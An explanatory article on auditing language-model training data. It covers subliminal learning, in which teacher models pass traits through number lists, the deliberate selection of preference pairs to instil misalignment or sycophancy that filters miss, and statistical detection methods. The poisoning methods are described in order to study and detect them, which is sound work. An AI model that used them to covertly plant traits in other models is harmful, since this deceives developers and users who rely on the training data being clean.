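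Developers can write a filter in advance for a topic they can name. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that uses rules and trained classifiers to find documents related to biological threats, so that a model can be trained without them. This filter can check documents one at a time because each is either about the topic or not. A similar filter for Paris would let every distance through, since none of them mentions Paris. To catch the implication, a program would have to find the city that fits many examples at once. That is feasible for a conclusion someone has already thought of, but the next dataset may imply a different one.

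Very different sets of examples can support the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues found at least 517 datasets for each of the eight behaviours they targeted. For all but one of their search methods, fewer than 0.5% of the examples in one dataset had a close match in another that the same method had found for the same behaviour. A filter built to recognize the examples in one dataset would therefore miss nearly all of those in another. An auditor can instead read many examples from one source together and ask who would have written them all, although researchers who tried to predict the effects of such datasets did only slightly better than chance.

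## Faint signals that no reader can see

A model can pick up a trait from training examples unrelated to it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a model that it loved owls, then had it write lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those lists, the copy began to name owls as its favourite animal. They called this effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

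Most later experiments follow the same steps:

1. A system prompt gives the teacher a trait, for example "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences. A typical prompt lists five numbers and asks for up to ten more.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining replies, often 10,000 of them. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the teacher's system prompt.
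5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with wolves and the open model Qwen2.5-7B. With the best of eight training settings, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, up from 8.9% before training. Training on any list of numbers might shift a model's tastes a little, so *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) counts a trait as transferred only if the student also shows it more than a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

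Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. It also occurred when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that language models that inspected the data could not tell which animal the teacher preferred. For the effect to occur with number lists, the teacher and student generally had to start from the same base model.

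### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If the teacher is a slightly fine-tuned version of the student's starting model, training the student to copy the teacher's outputs should make it more like the teacher in general, whatever those outputs are about.

Suppose the loss is squared error and fine-tuning moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. The teacher's output on any input then changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each parameter affects each part of the output. If a student with the teacher's original parameters takes a small step towards this new output, its parameters move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product of that direction with Δ is |*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs on that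 input differ. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting parameters, because its *J* is different.

The theorem covers only small steps. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, whereas most experiments change the teacher's system prompt. The theorem gives no reason to expect a trait to pass between unrelated models, though later experiments achieved this.

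### Every example leans a little

Aden-Ali and colleagues offer a more general account that needs no teacher. They describe a model by the probability it gives to a response *r* when it has a system prompt *s* and a user's prompt *p*, and assume that

log Pr[*r*|*s*,*p*] ≈ ⟨*ψ*(*p*,*r*), *φ*(*s*)⟩

Here *φ*(*s*) is a list of numbers representing the system prompt, and *ψ*(*p*,*r*) is a list of the same length representing the prompt and response together. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The assumption rests on earlier measurements by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, who found that lists of about 10,000 numbers reproduced most of the structure in the log-probabilities of many language models. Shetty and colleagues add that this structure is absent from untrained models and emerges during pre-training.

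If *s* describes a behaviour, such as loving owls, then an example's lean towards that behaviour is

score = log Pr[*r*|*s*,*p*] − log Pr[*r*|*p*] ≈ ⟨*ψ*(*p*,*r*), *φ*(*s*) − *φ*(∅)⟩

where ∅ means no system prompt. A positive score means that the response is more probable from a model told to behave that way. This score is the small correlation that almost any example has with almost any behaviour, since two long lists of numbers are seldom exactly perpendicular.

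As an invented example with two-number lists, let *φ*(∅) = (1, 2) and *φ*(*s*) = (3, 2), where *s* is the owl prompt.

| Response | *ψ* | Log-probability without the owl prompt | Log-probability with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Owls", when asked for a favourite animal | (1, −2.5) | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| Number list A | (0.05, −30) | −59.95 | −59.85 | +0.1 |
| Number list B | (−0.05, −30) | −60.05 | −60.15 | −0.1 |

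The owl prompt makes list A about 11% more probable and list B about 10% less probable, though neither has anything to do with owls. Now suppose someone trains the model on 10,000 lists like A. Training makes a response more probable by making other responses to the same prompt less probable, so the −30 that all number lists share cancels out. Each list then pushes the model by 0.05 along the first coordinate, and these pushes add up to 500 in exactly the direction of the owl prompt.

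Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that fine-tuning mainly moves *φ*(∅), the model's default state, and hardly changes *ψ*. If training moves the default from (1, 2) to (2, 2), the log-probability of "Owls" rises from −4 to −3, and its probability from 1.8% to 5%. The model then behaves as if it had half of the owl prompt, even though the fine-tuning data never mentioned owls.

This also explains the original experiment. A teacher with a system prompt tends to write what that prompt makes more probable. The average score over all the responses it might write equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output distributions with and without the prompt, which is always positive unless the prompt doesn't change the distribution, in which case it is zero.

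### Measuring the lean of a dataset

Averaging the score over all examples measures how far a dataset leans towards a behaviour. Ye and colleagues divide each example's score by its number of tokens so that long responses don't dominate. An auditor can calculate this without training anything, but needs the right model and must suspect the right behaviour.

The lean can be large in data that a teacher wrote itself. In number lists from animal-loving teachers, Hu and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.410 under the teacher's own prompt and 0.516 under the default one. The difference, 0.106, is the average score, evidently per token. At that rate, a 40-token list would score about 4.2, which means it is nearly 70 times as probable under the teacher's prompt as under the default. An ordinary reader would see nothing in such a list, but a reviewer who had the teacher's model and already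 knew its prompt might be able to flag single lists. Whether the lean is an aggregate property therefore depends on the reviewer, as with code that has security holes.

A high score doesn't prove that the data will teach the behaviour. Hu and colleagues also used an optimizer to find strings of gibberish that fit the lists well. The strings from one method lowered the loss to 0.452, more than halfway to the loss under the teacher's prompt, but hardly changed the model's favourite animal. An auditor should therefore compare a prompt's score with the scores of other system prompts on the same data, and with its own score on neutral data. In theory, no prompt fits the teacher's data better than the one that produced it. SALVE, a method explained in a later section, uses this fact to search for the prompt.

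### Finding owls in ordinary preferences

To produce a behaviour from ordinary data, Aden-Ali and colleagues selected pairs from Tülu 2.5, a public preference dataset. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. They kept the 10% of pairs with the highest differences and removed any directly related to the target behaviour. Then they trained models on the remaining pairs and gave them no system prompt.

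A model trained on pairs that never mention elephants compared personal finances to a garden and warned about "the elephant in the bushes". Pairs written only in English made a model answer in another language. Pairs selected with a prompt about an evil ruler made models give more harmful answers. However, one published example answers a question that asks the model to imagine ruling a kingdom, which invites a harmful answer.

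The same pairs also worked on models that had played no part in selecting them, which Hu and colleagues confirmed independently. They used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, aiming to increase either sycophancy or misalignment. After DPO on these pairs, OLMo 2 and four unrelated models all showed more of the intended trait than after training on random pairs. The four included Llama 3.1 8B, which had barely responded to number lists.

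Log-linearity predicts this if different models represent prompts and responses in similar ways, but the theorem about shared starting points doesn't. Number lists, however, seldom transfer traits between different models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because a trait affects a model's output partly through meaning, which models share, and partly through quirks of that model's internals, and a list of numbers can carry only the quirks. They found that the internal direction for a trait in OLMo 3 made that model worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

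Responses in ordinary language can carry more meaning, even after filtering. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect called phantom transfer. A teacher model with a trait such as admiration for the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and students from other model families pick up the trait even after a filter removes every answer in which a judge model noticed it. Later researchers found that people and language models could often identify subtle traces of the trait by reading the data, so some transfer between families may come from hints that a more careful reader would notice. The sycophancy pairs could also contain such hints, for example if the chosen responses tend to open a little more agreeably. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models through numbers alone.

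The 25,000 pairs were deliberately selected and made up about 3% of the collection, and other pairs lean the opposite way. The experiments show that ordinary data contains pairs that can produce many unwanted traits, but they don't show that an ordinary dataset as a whole leans strongly towards any of those traits.

### What carries the trait?

The leaning score shows that a signal exists but not how a model stores or learns it. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms for number lists: entangled tokens, divergence tokens and steering vectors.

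The first explanation relies on overlap between tokens. A model has an output vector for each of its many thousands of tokens, and these vectors have too few dimensions to all be independent. Zur and colleagues (2025) argued that making "owl" more probable therefore also makes certain numbers more probable. The teacher writes those numbers more often, and a student that learns to write them becomes more likely to say "owl".

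Overlap of this kind can carry a preference. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which none of the preference for a favourite number transferred when the number's output vector had no overlap with its neighbours. The effect was small, though, and the paper doesn't claim that overlap is the main carrier. Blank and colleagues point out that subliminal learning still occurs when researchers train only on tokens not entangled with the animal.

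Schrodi and colleagues instead locate the signal in divergence tokens. At most points in a list, teachers with different traits would write the same token. Occasionally several numbers are about equally likely, and the trait determines which one the teacher picks. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappears when training skips these positions. This fits the leaning score, which is a sum over tokens. If a trait changes the teacher's choice at only a few positions, those positions will contribute most of the score.

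Blank and colleagues studied what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour one way, for example towards talking about cats. They computed one by averaging the difference that the teacher's system prompt makes to its internal activity, and found that training moves the student in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists, students acquired almost none of the teacher's behaviour. When they undid the student's change along the direction it had learned, more than half of the effect disappeared.

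The researchers' account also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. For 16 animals, they added the teacher's direction to an untrained Qwen model and recorded how often the model then named the animal. That rate correlated at 0.75 with how often trained students named the same animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the direction nor training on the lists had any effect.

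In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared measures inspired by these ideas. For sets of 30 traits, such as favourite colours, they recorded how much training on each teacher's data changed the probability of every trait in the set. Across 12 settings, the correlation between these changes and the effect of steering with the teacher's direction ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. For a measure based on entangled tokens, the correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.44.

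Steering vectors describe the change in the student, and divergence tokens show where in the data that change comes from, so the two explanations are compatible. Token entanglement looks like a minor contributor. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, show that the signal can arise without a teacher. They trained models on uniformly random numbers and left chosen numbers out of the loss. Leaving out the numbers that pushed a model away from elephants made it name the elephant as its favourite animal. Which numbers worked best depended on the model, and even on the random seed of the training run. The bias in such data is relative to a particular model, so it may be undetectable with any other.

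### Why the effect comes and goes

Subliminal learning often fails, and researchers disagree about what this means. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank sets how many independent ways it can change the model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter.

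The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student, trained with Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt and in 12.9% when tested without one. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which seems to trigger it because the word appeared in every training example.

Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about rank. Lower ranks need a higher learning rate, and when the researchers tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. High-rank students also acquired the trait when the researchers penalized large changes or used more lists. Repeating a small set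 of lists helped less than adding new ones.

They conclude that the effect depends on how tightly training constrains the model, not on LoRA itself. This is probably because a model free to change in many ways can fit the lists piece by piece, while a constrained one has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as "loves cats". To avoid side effects, developers often limit how far fine-tuning can move a model, but that precaution can make this kind of side effect worse.

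Full fine-tuning isn't a reliable protection either. Feng and colleagues found that a student needs orders of magnitude more data to acquire the trait through full fine-tuning than through a rank-2 add-on. But Morgulis and Hewitt achieved transfer under full fine-tuning with a stronger teacher, whose trait came from a steering vector instead of a system prompt. Steered teachers produced a meaningful effect in all four models tested, including Llama and Phi, while prompted teachers did so in only one. Steered teachers could even make a student assign more probability to whole phrases such as "AI is superior to humans".

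A dataset can carry a trait even if a student trained on it doesn't show that trait. Hu and colleagues could recover the teacher's prompt from lists written by Llama 3 models, although Llama students trained on those lists hardly changed. They suspected that the usual training method makes it hard for a student to learn anything that works like a system prompt. The Llama students acquired the trait when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent the students' input tokens. A dataset that looks safe in one training setup could therefore have an effect in another.

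Tests can also miss a trait that the student acquired. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than "emerald". An auditor who checked only for emerald might conclude that the student had not changed.

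### Could it happen by accident?

A model that writes training data for its successor may have a trait that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's goblins passed from one model to the next partly through such data, but anyone who knew to look for them could see them there. The experiments suggest a less visible route. After a filter removed every creature word, the remaining responses might still lean slightly towards the playful style that produced the goblins. OpenAI has not reported testing this.

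Some common practices would make such a transfer more likely. A developer's next model often shares a base with the model that writes its training data. Blank and colleagues found that trait directions from the instruction-following version of OLMo 3 also helped predict text from its reasoning version, and vice versa. Real training sets are also far larger than 10,000 examples, and more unique data strengthens the effect. A developer who uses a language model to choose which examples to keep may unintentionally select for a trait of that model, much as Aden-Ali and colleagues did on purpose.

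Several things can weaken the effect of these faint signals. Different parts of a training set may lean in different directions and partly cancel out. When Hu and colleagues replaced some of a teacher's lists with random or neutral ones, the student's preference weakened as the share of replacements grew. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on SFT data, which is often less diverse than preference data and may already lean towards some other behaviour. The trait of a teacher told to think about cats all the time is also much stronger than most accidental traits.

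If a trait did pass unnoticed, it could show up outside the setting where developers look for it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on number lists from a teacher model, then used it to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often than before, but the teacher's preferred colour or style did not carry over to the images.

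There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In all of these studies, researchers put the trait into the teacher or selected the data for it, and none documents an accidental case in a model that people use. Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1 show that commercial models can be susceptible, but Zhao and Zhong leave closed frontier models and transfer between different models to future work. The evidence is also weaker for dangerous traits than for favourite animals. Morgulis and Hewitt describe the misalignment transferred in earlier studies as statistically significant but modest, and as a general shift rather than a specific disposition.

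## Counting and testing: statistical audits

The easiest audit is to read a random sample of the training set. If a pattern occurs in a fraction *p* of the examples, the chance that *n* random examples include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *n* reaches about 3/*p*, because ln 20 ≈ 3. For a 95% chance of seeing the pattern at least once, a reader needs about 30 examples if it occurs in 10% of the set, and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%.

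Reading a sample works well for finding common patterns. About a tenth of Tülu 3's SFT responses end with "I hope it is correct", so a reader would see the phrase about five times in 50 responses. The roughly 250 prompts behind the model's denial of true inventions are much harder to find among 939,344 examples. A reader would need to sample about 11,000 examples, which would take 94 hours at half a minute each.

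Even then, a reader can't recognise a pattern from one example. A response that corrects a false claim about James Watt looks like good behaviour, so the reader would probably move on. To have a 95% chance of seeing five such examples, the reader would need a sample of about 34,000, and would have to remember the first example on reaching the fifth. Reading still helps auditors decide what to count, but counting across the whole set requires software.

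### Lift, z-scores and mutual information

A simple count shows how often a feature occurs, such as a word, a sentence template or a bulleted list. To find cues, an auditor also needs to know what the feature occurs with. Let *f* be a feature and *g* a group of examples, such as one chunk or all the refusals. Then

lift = *P*(*f* and *g*) / (*P*(*f*) × *P*(*g*)) = *P*(*g*|*f*) / *P*(*g*)

A lift of 1 means the two features are independent. Researchers often use the logarithm of the lift, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is 0 for independent features.

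Murray and colleagues counted about 2,000 uses of "elucidate", and about 1,700 of them (85%) are in the coding chunk, Evol CodeAlpaca. That chunk contains 107,276 of the 939,344 examples, or 11.4%, so we would expect about 228 of the uses there by chance. The lift is 1,700/228 ≈ 7.4, and the PMI is log₂ 7.4 ≈ 2.9 bits.

Lift alone is misleading for rare words. A word that occurs only once, in the coding chunk, has a lift of 1/0.114 ≈ 8.8. This is higher than the lift of "elucidate", but a single use would land in that chunk by chance 11% of the time. Gardner and colleagues point out that a strict ranking by PMI puts such words at the top, so earlier researchers had to exclude rare words with arbitrary cutoffs. They use a z-score instead, which takes the number of occurrences into account:

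*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the feature occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences in the group, and *p*₀ is the share expected by chance. For "elucidate", *z* = (0.85 − 0.114) / √(0.114 × 0.886 / 2,000) ≈ 103. A *z* above 5 would arise by chance less than once in three million tests.

The formula assumes that each use is independent, which is unlikely if one model wrote many of the prompts. If only one use in ten were independent, *z* would shrink by a factor of √10, to about 33. That is still overwhelming evidence, but the same correction would reduce a *z* of 6 to an unconvincing 1.9.

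A reader would miss "elucidate" because at most 1.6% of the coding examples contain it, even though it is 44 times as common there as in the rest of the set.

Mutual information, a related measure, averages over all examples, including those without the feature:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*)

The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures how uncertain the value of *Y* is, and *H*(*Y*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once *A* is known. Knowing whether an example contains "elucidate" removes about 0.9% of the uncertainty about whether it belongs to the coding chunk, because 99.8% of examples don't contain the word. A rare cue can therefore nearly determine *Y* when it appears and still have mutual information with *Y* close to zero.

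### Counting at the scale of the web

The makers of large text collections have often described how they built them, but not what they contain. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, showed that anyone with a powerful enough computer could find out. They applied their counting and search tools to more than 35 terabytes of text in ten collections used to train well-known models. Ten-word phrases are too numerous to hold in memory, so the tools store a short code for each one and occasionally miscount when two phrases share a code.

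About half of the documents in RedPajama, a public collection modelled on the training data for Llama, were exact duplicates. C4 contained a run of ten question marks 9 million times, and The Pile had 7,533 documents containing only whitespace. The researchers also plotted how many documents had each length. Neighbouring lengths should be about equally common, so a spike at one length suggests that software generated the documents from a template or cut them off at a fixed size. An auditor can find templates this way without knowing their wording.

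Developers now routinely count shared phrases to check whether test questions have leaked into training data. Ai2 removed 11.3% of NuminaMath from Tülu 3's data because of overlap with a maths test. It also tried comparing embeddings, but had trouble telling a reworded test question from a different question of the same kind.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched a training corpus for 13-word sequences that also appeared in 12 test tasks. For nine of the tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions matched in any sample. It then removed the overlap from the training data and trained again. The advantage of the paper's data filter over random selection fell only from 4.13 to 3.40 percentage points, so leaked questions could not explain most of the advantage.

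### Measuring repetition by compression

Compression software shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks more. This gives a quick measure of repetition in a dataset *D*:

compression ratio = size of *D* / size of *D* after compression

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared this ratio with slower measures on news summaries by six models and found that it captured much of the same information. A variant compresses the parts of speech instead of the words, which makes it sensitive to sentence templates. This variant revealed the most differences between summaries by people and by models.

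Long texts tend to look more repetitive. In the same study, full news articles had a ratio of 2.62, but their first three sentences had a ratio of 2.37. An auditor should therefore cut texts to the same length before comparing them. *CurLL* (2025) used compression to check a synthetic training set written for children aged ten or under. The set shrank to 31–36% of its original size, compared with 38% for Wikipedia, which suggests it is only slightly more repetitive.

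A single compression ratio for the whole set doesn't show which phrase recurs. The usual program, gzip, searches for repeats only in the previous 32 kilobytes of text, about 5,000 words. It will detect a phrase that occurs in one in ten responses but will usually miss one that occurs in one in a thousand, so compression would not have revealed "elucidate" or the early goblins.

### What a classifier can guess

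An auditor can train a classifier to find features instead of choosing which ones to count. In a partial-input test, the classifier gets only part of each example and predicts the label. If it beats guessing on held-out examples, that part contains a cue. The best-known case is the hypothesis-only classifiers that exposed SNLI's annotation artifacts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) repeated the test with a small neural network, which scored 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. Guessing would score 33.3%, but the paper argues that 61.6% is the fairer baseline because a model can reach it without comparing the sentences.

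The same method could work on post-training data. An auditor could delete the words from every prompt, leaving only the punctuation, headings and layout, and train a classifier to predict whether the response is a refusal. If it succeeds, the style of the prompt predicts refusals, though the cue might be legitimate, as when indented lines predict a response about code. If it fails, there might still be a cue that a stronger classifier would detect, or one that depends on a combination of style and content. The auditor also has to keep near-copies on the same side of the split between training and held-out examples, or the classifier can score well by memorizing them.

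A classifier can also be trained to predict which chunk an example came from. This is a kind of two-sample test, which checks whether two collections could be random samples from the same source. If the chunks are the same size and don't differ, the classifier's accuracy on *m* held-out examples should be 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√*m*). With 10,000 held-out examples, an accuracy of 52% is four standard errors above chance. If the chunks differ only by a lean of 0.05 standard deviations, like the one in the first section, the classifier can be at most 51% accurate, and the auditor would need 22,500 held-out examples for that accuracy to be three standard errors above chance.

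Another two-sample test uses the energy distance between sets of embeddings:

2E|*X* − *Y*| − E|*X* − *X′*| − E|*Y* − *Y′*|

where E is an average, *X* and *X′* are random examples from one set, and *Y* and *Y′* are random examples from the other. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same. To see whether an observed distance could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the examples between the sets and recalculates it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses an energy-based test for a different purpose, to determine whether a model was trained on a given collection of documents.

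Two chunks made for different purposes will nearly always differ, so testing whether they differ reveals little. The test is more useful on sets that ought to match, such as two batches from the same pipeline or a dataset before and after a filter that should only have removed errors.

### An audit method from medicine

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a set of skin images from two clinics. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, used its own type of camera and often placed a ruler in the picture to track growth. A model trained on these images could learn that rulers indicate cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports a similar case, in which a model learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with cancer and gave 40% more false positives when the markings were present.

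Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a method for finding such shortcuts before training. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, call it G-AUDIT. It gives every recorded attribute two scores:

- Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for the number of categories. It measures how much the attribute reveals about the right answer.
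- Detectability measures how easily a model can read the attribute from the data. The auditor trains a model to predict the attribute from the image or text, then calculates the mutual information between its predictions on held-out examples and the true values.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. A model can't use a camera type that leaves no trace in the image, and using one that is unrelated to the diagnosis wouldn't improve its predictions. If a disease changes how the image looks, the attribute predictor might infer the attribute from signs of the disease. To prevent this, the researchers train a separate attribute predictor for each diagnosis.

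They tested G-AUDIT on 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The highest risks came from the year and original size of the image rather than from facts about the patient. Although the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, a model could still infer the original height, presumably from traces of the camera or clinic. Skin colour was moderately easy to detect but gave no information about the diagnosis in this dataset.

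To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial mark to the data, such as a watermark or an extra word, and vary how often it agrees with the label. They then train a model on this data and test it on examples where the mark always indicates the wrong label. When the mark was as informative about the label as year or image size, the model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and their relationship with the label seldom reverses completely. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of this method, planted artifacts in medical images and reliably identified even nearly imperceptible ones.

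For post-training data, the attribute could be the chunk or the prompt's layout, and the label could be whether the response is a refusal. G-AUDIT can score only attributes that someone has recorded, and mutual information gives rare cues a low score. The word "elucidate" would rank near the bottom, so an auditor should also check the lift and z-score of rare features.

### Thousands of tests at once

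If an auditor tests 10,000 words at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will look significant even if none has a real link to the behaviour. The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI at an overall level of 1%, so each word needed a p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong by chance) below 0.01/28,000, which corresponds to a *z* of about 5.

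The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most *k* × *q*/*m*, where *q* is the acceptable share of false findings. The auditor then reports the features with the *k* smallest p-values. In this invented example, *m* is 10,000 and *q* is 5%.

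| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| 60 | 0.000004 | 0.0003 | 0.000005 |
| 61 | 0.000006 | 0.000305 | 0.000005 |
| 150 | 0.0007 | 0.00075 | 0.000005 |
| 151 | 0.0009 | 0.000755 | 0.000005 |

If every later p-value also exceeds its limit, the auditor reports 150 features and should expect at most 7 or 8 of them to be false. Bonferroni would keep only 60, but would have at most a 5% chance of including any false one. An auditor who plans to check each finding by hand can usually accept the longer list. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

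Neither correction removes effects that are real but trivial. Suppose a word occurs a million times in Tülu 3's data, and 11.6% of its uses are in the coding chunk instead of the expected 11.4%. Its *z* is above 5, although its lift is only about 1.02. In SNLI, a word that occurs 100 times has to appear with one label 57% of the time to pass Gardner and colleagues' threshold, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%, compared with 33% by chance. A sensible procedure uses significance to discard flukes and then ranks the remaining features by lift.

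Small effects can still matter when many of them point in the same direction or when DPO amplifies them. An auditor who suspects that the chosen responses in a preference dataset are more flattering than the rejected ones should therefore test a list of flattering phrases together, because each phrase alone may have a negligible lift.

### When pooling reverses a pattern

A link between two features can reverse when chunks of a training set are combined, an effect called Simpson's paradox. For example, formal prompts could be refused less often than informal ones in each of two chunks, but more often when the chunks are combined.

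| Chunk | Formal prompts refused | Informal prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 540 of 900 (60%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Chat | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Both | 541 of 1,000 (54%) | 88 of 1,000 (9%) |

In the combined set, formal prompts are six times as likely as other prompts to get a refusal, because most of them come from the safety chunk. An auditor who checked each chunk separately would conclude that formal wording makes refusals slightly less likely, and would miss the cue that combining the chunks created.

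In medicine, the figures within each group are often the ones to trust. For a training set, which figures to trust depends on what else the model can use to tell the chunks apart, because the examples don't come with chunk labels. The model has less reason to use formality if dangerous subjects already make the safety prompts easy to recognize, but formality becomes a useful clue if the subjects are similar in both chunks. An auditor should therefore calculate the figures within each chunk and across the whole set, and treat a large difference between them as a sign that the mix has created a cue.

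Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 passages from medical records for shortcuts in detecting stigmatizing language and encountered a related problem. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But race and sex also differed widely between specialties. About 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, and all the obstetric and gynaecological patients were female. A link between race and stigmatizing language in the pooled data could therefore come partly from differences between specialties.

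Splitting the data can also create false patterns. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of two unrelated conditions that both increase the risk of death. Among patients who died, those without one condition are more likely to have had the other. A quality filter can have the same effect on training data. If it keeps only responses that are long or well formatted, every short response left will be well formatted, even if length and formatting were unrelated before.

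### Compared with what?

Every lift and z-score depends on a baseline. The expected count of 228 for "elucidate" comes from assuming that uses are proportional to the number of examples. If the coding examples were long and contained 30% of all the words, an expected count proportional to words would be 600, and the lift would fall from 7.4 to 2.8. Counting the examples that contain the word, instead of its total uses, reduces this problem, but longer examples still have more chances to contain it.

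The best comparison depends on what the auditor wants to find. If the auditor compares a maths chunk with the whole set, unsurprising words such as "triangle" will top the list. Murray and colleagues compared NuminaMath with the other maths chunks and found that its heavy use of LaTeX was specific to that chunk, not typical of maths data.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* makes a similar distinction between expected and unexpected differences. Diagnoses may legitimately vary with a patient's age, but the type of slide scanner should not. It adds that comparing a subset with the whole dataset can reveal bias in the subset, but finding bias in the whole dataset requires a good estimate of the target population. For an assistant, a sample of real users' prompts could provide that estimate. An auditor who compares a new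 training set only with last year's will miss any skew they share.

### Features nobody thought to count

Testing more features reduces statistical power only slightly. With 50,000 words and an overall significance level of 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a *z* of about 4.8. Testing all 1.25 billion pairs of those words raises that only to about 6.5. A bigger problem is that the important feature may not be on the list. A ranking of single words could put "elucidate" near the top, but someone would still have to notice that many of the words near it are also formal, and that formality is the real cue.

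*UNMASK* (2026), a tool for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a language model to suggest features to count. The model reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't needed for the task. For each pattern, it writes a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Software can then run the same code on every example. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead counts features inside a model, and found the link between maths prompts and "I hope it is correct" in 10,000 Tülu 3 examples without predefined labels.

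A language model can propose only patterns that are visible in the examples it is given. If an auditor divided Tülu 3's data at random into batches of 100, only about three of the 9,400 batches would contain two or more of the prompts about false inventions. To make such a pattern visible, the auditor has to group similar examples before anyone reads them.

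## Clustering the data and having language models describe it

A developer could ask a capable language model whether anything is wrong with each example in Tülu 3's SFT data. The model might reject some bad examples, but however capable it is, it would pass each of the formally worded coding requests because it reviews only one example at a time.

The same model is more useful if it describes each example instead of judging it. "The prompt uses formal vocabulary" and "the response contains code" are unremarkable facts about one example, but software can count how often they occur together across the set. A pass or fail verdict discards that information. The model has to write the descriptions before anyone knows which details matter, though, and software can't count details the descriptions omit.

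### Grouping similar examples

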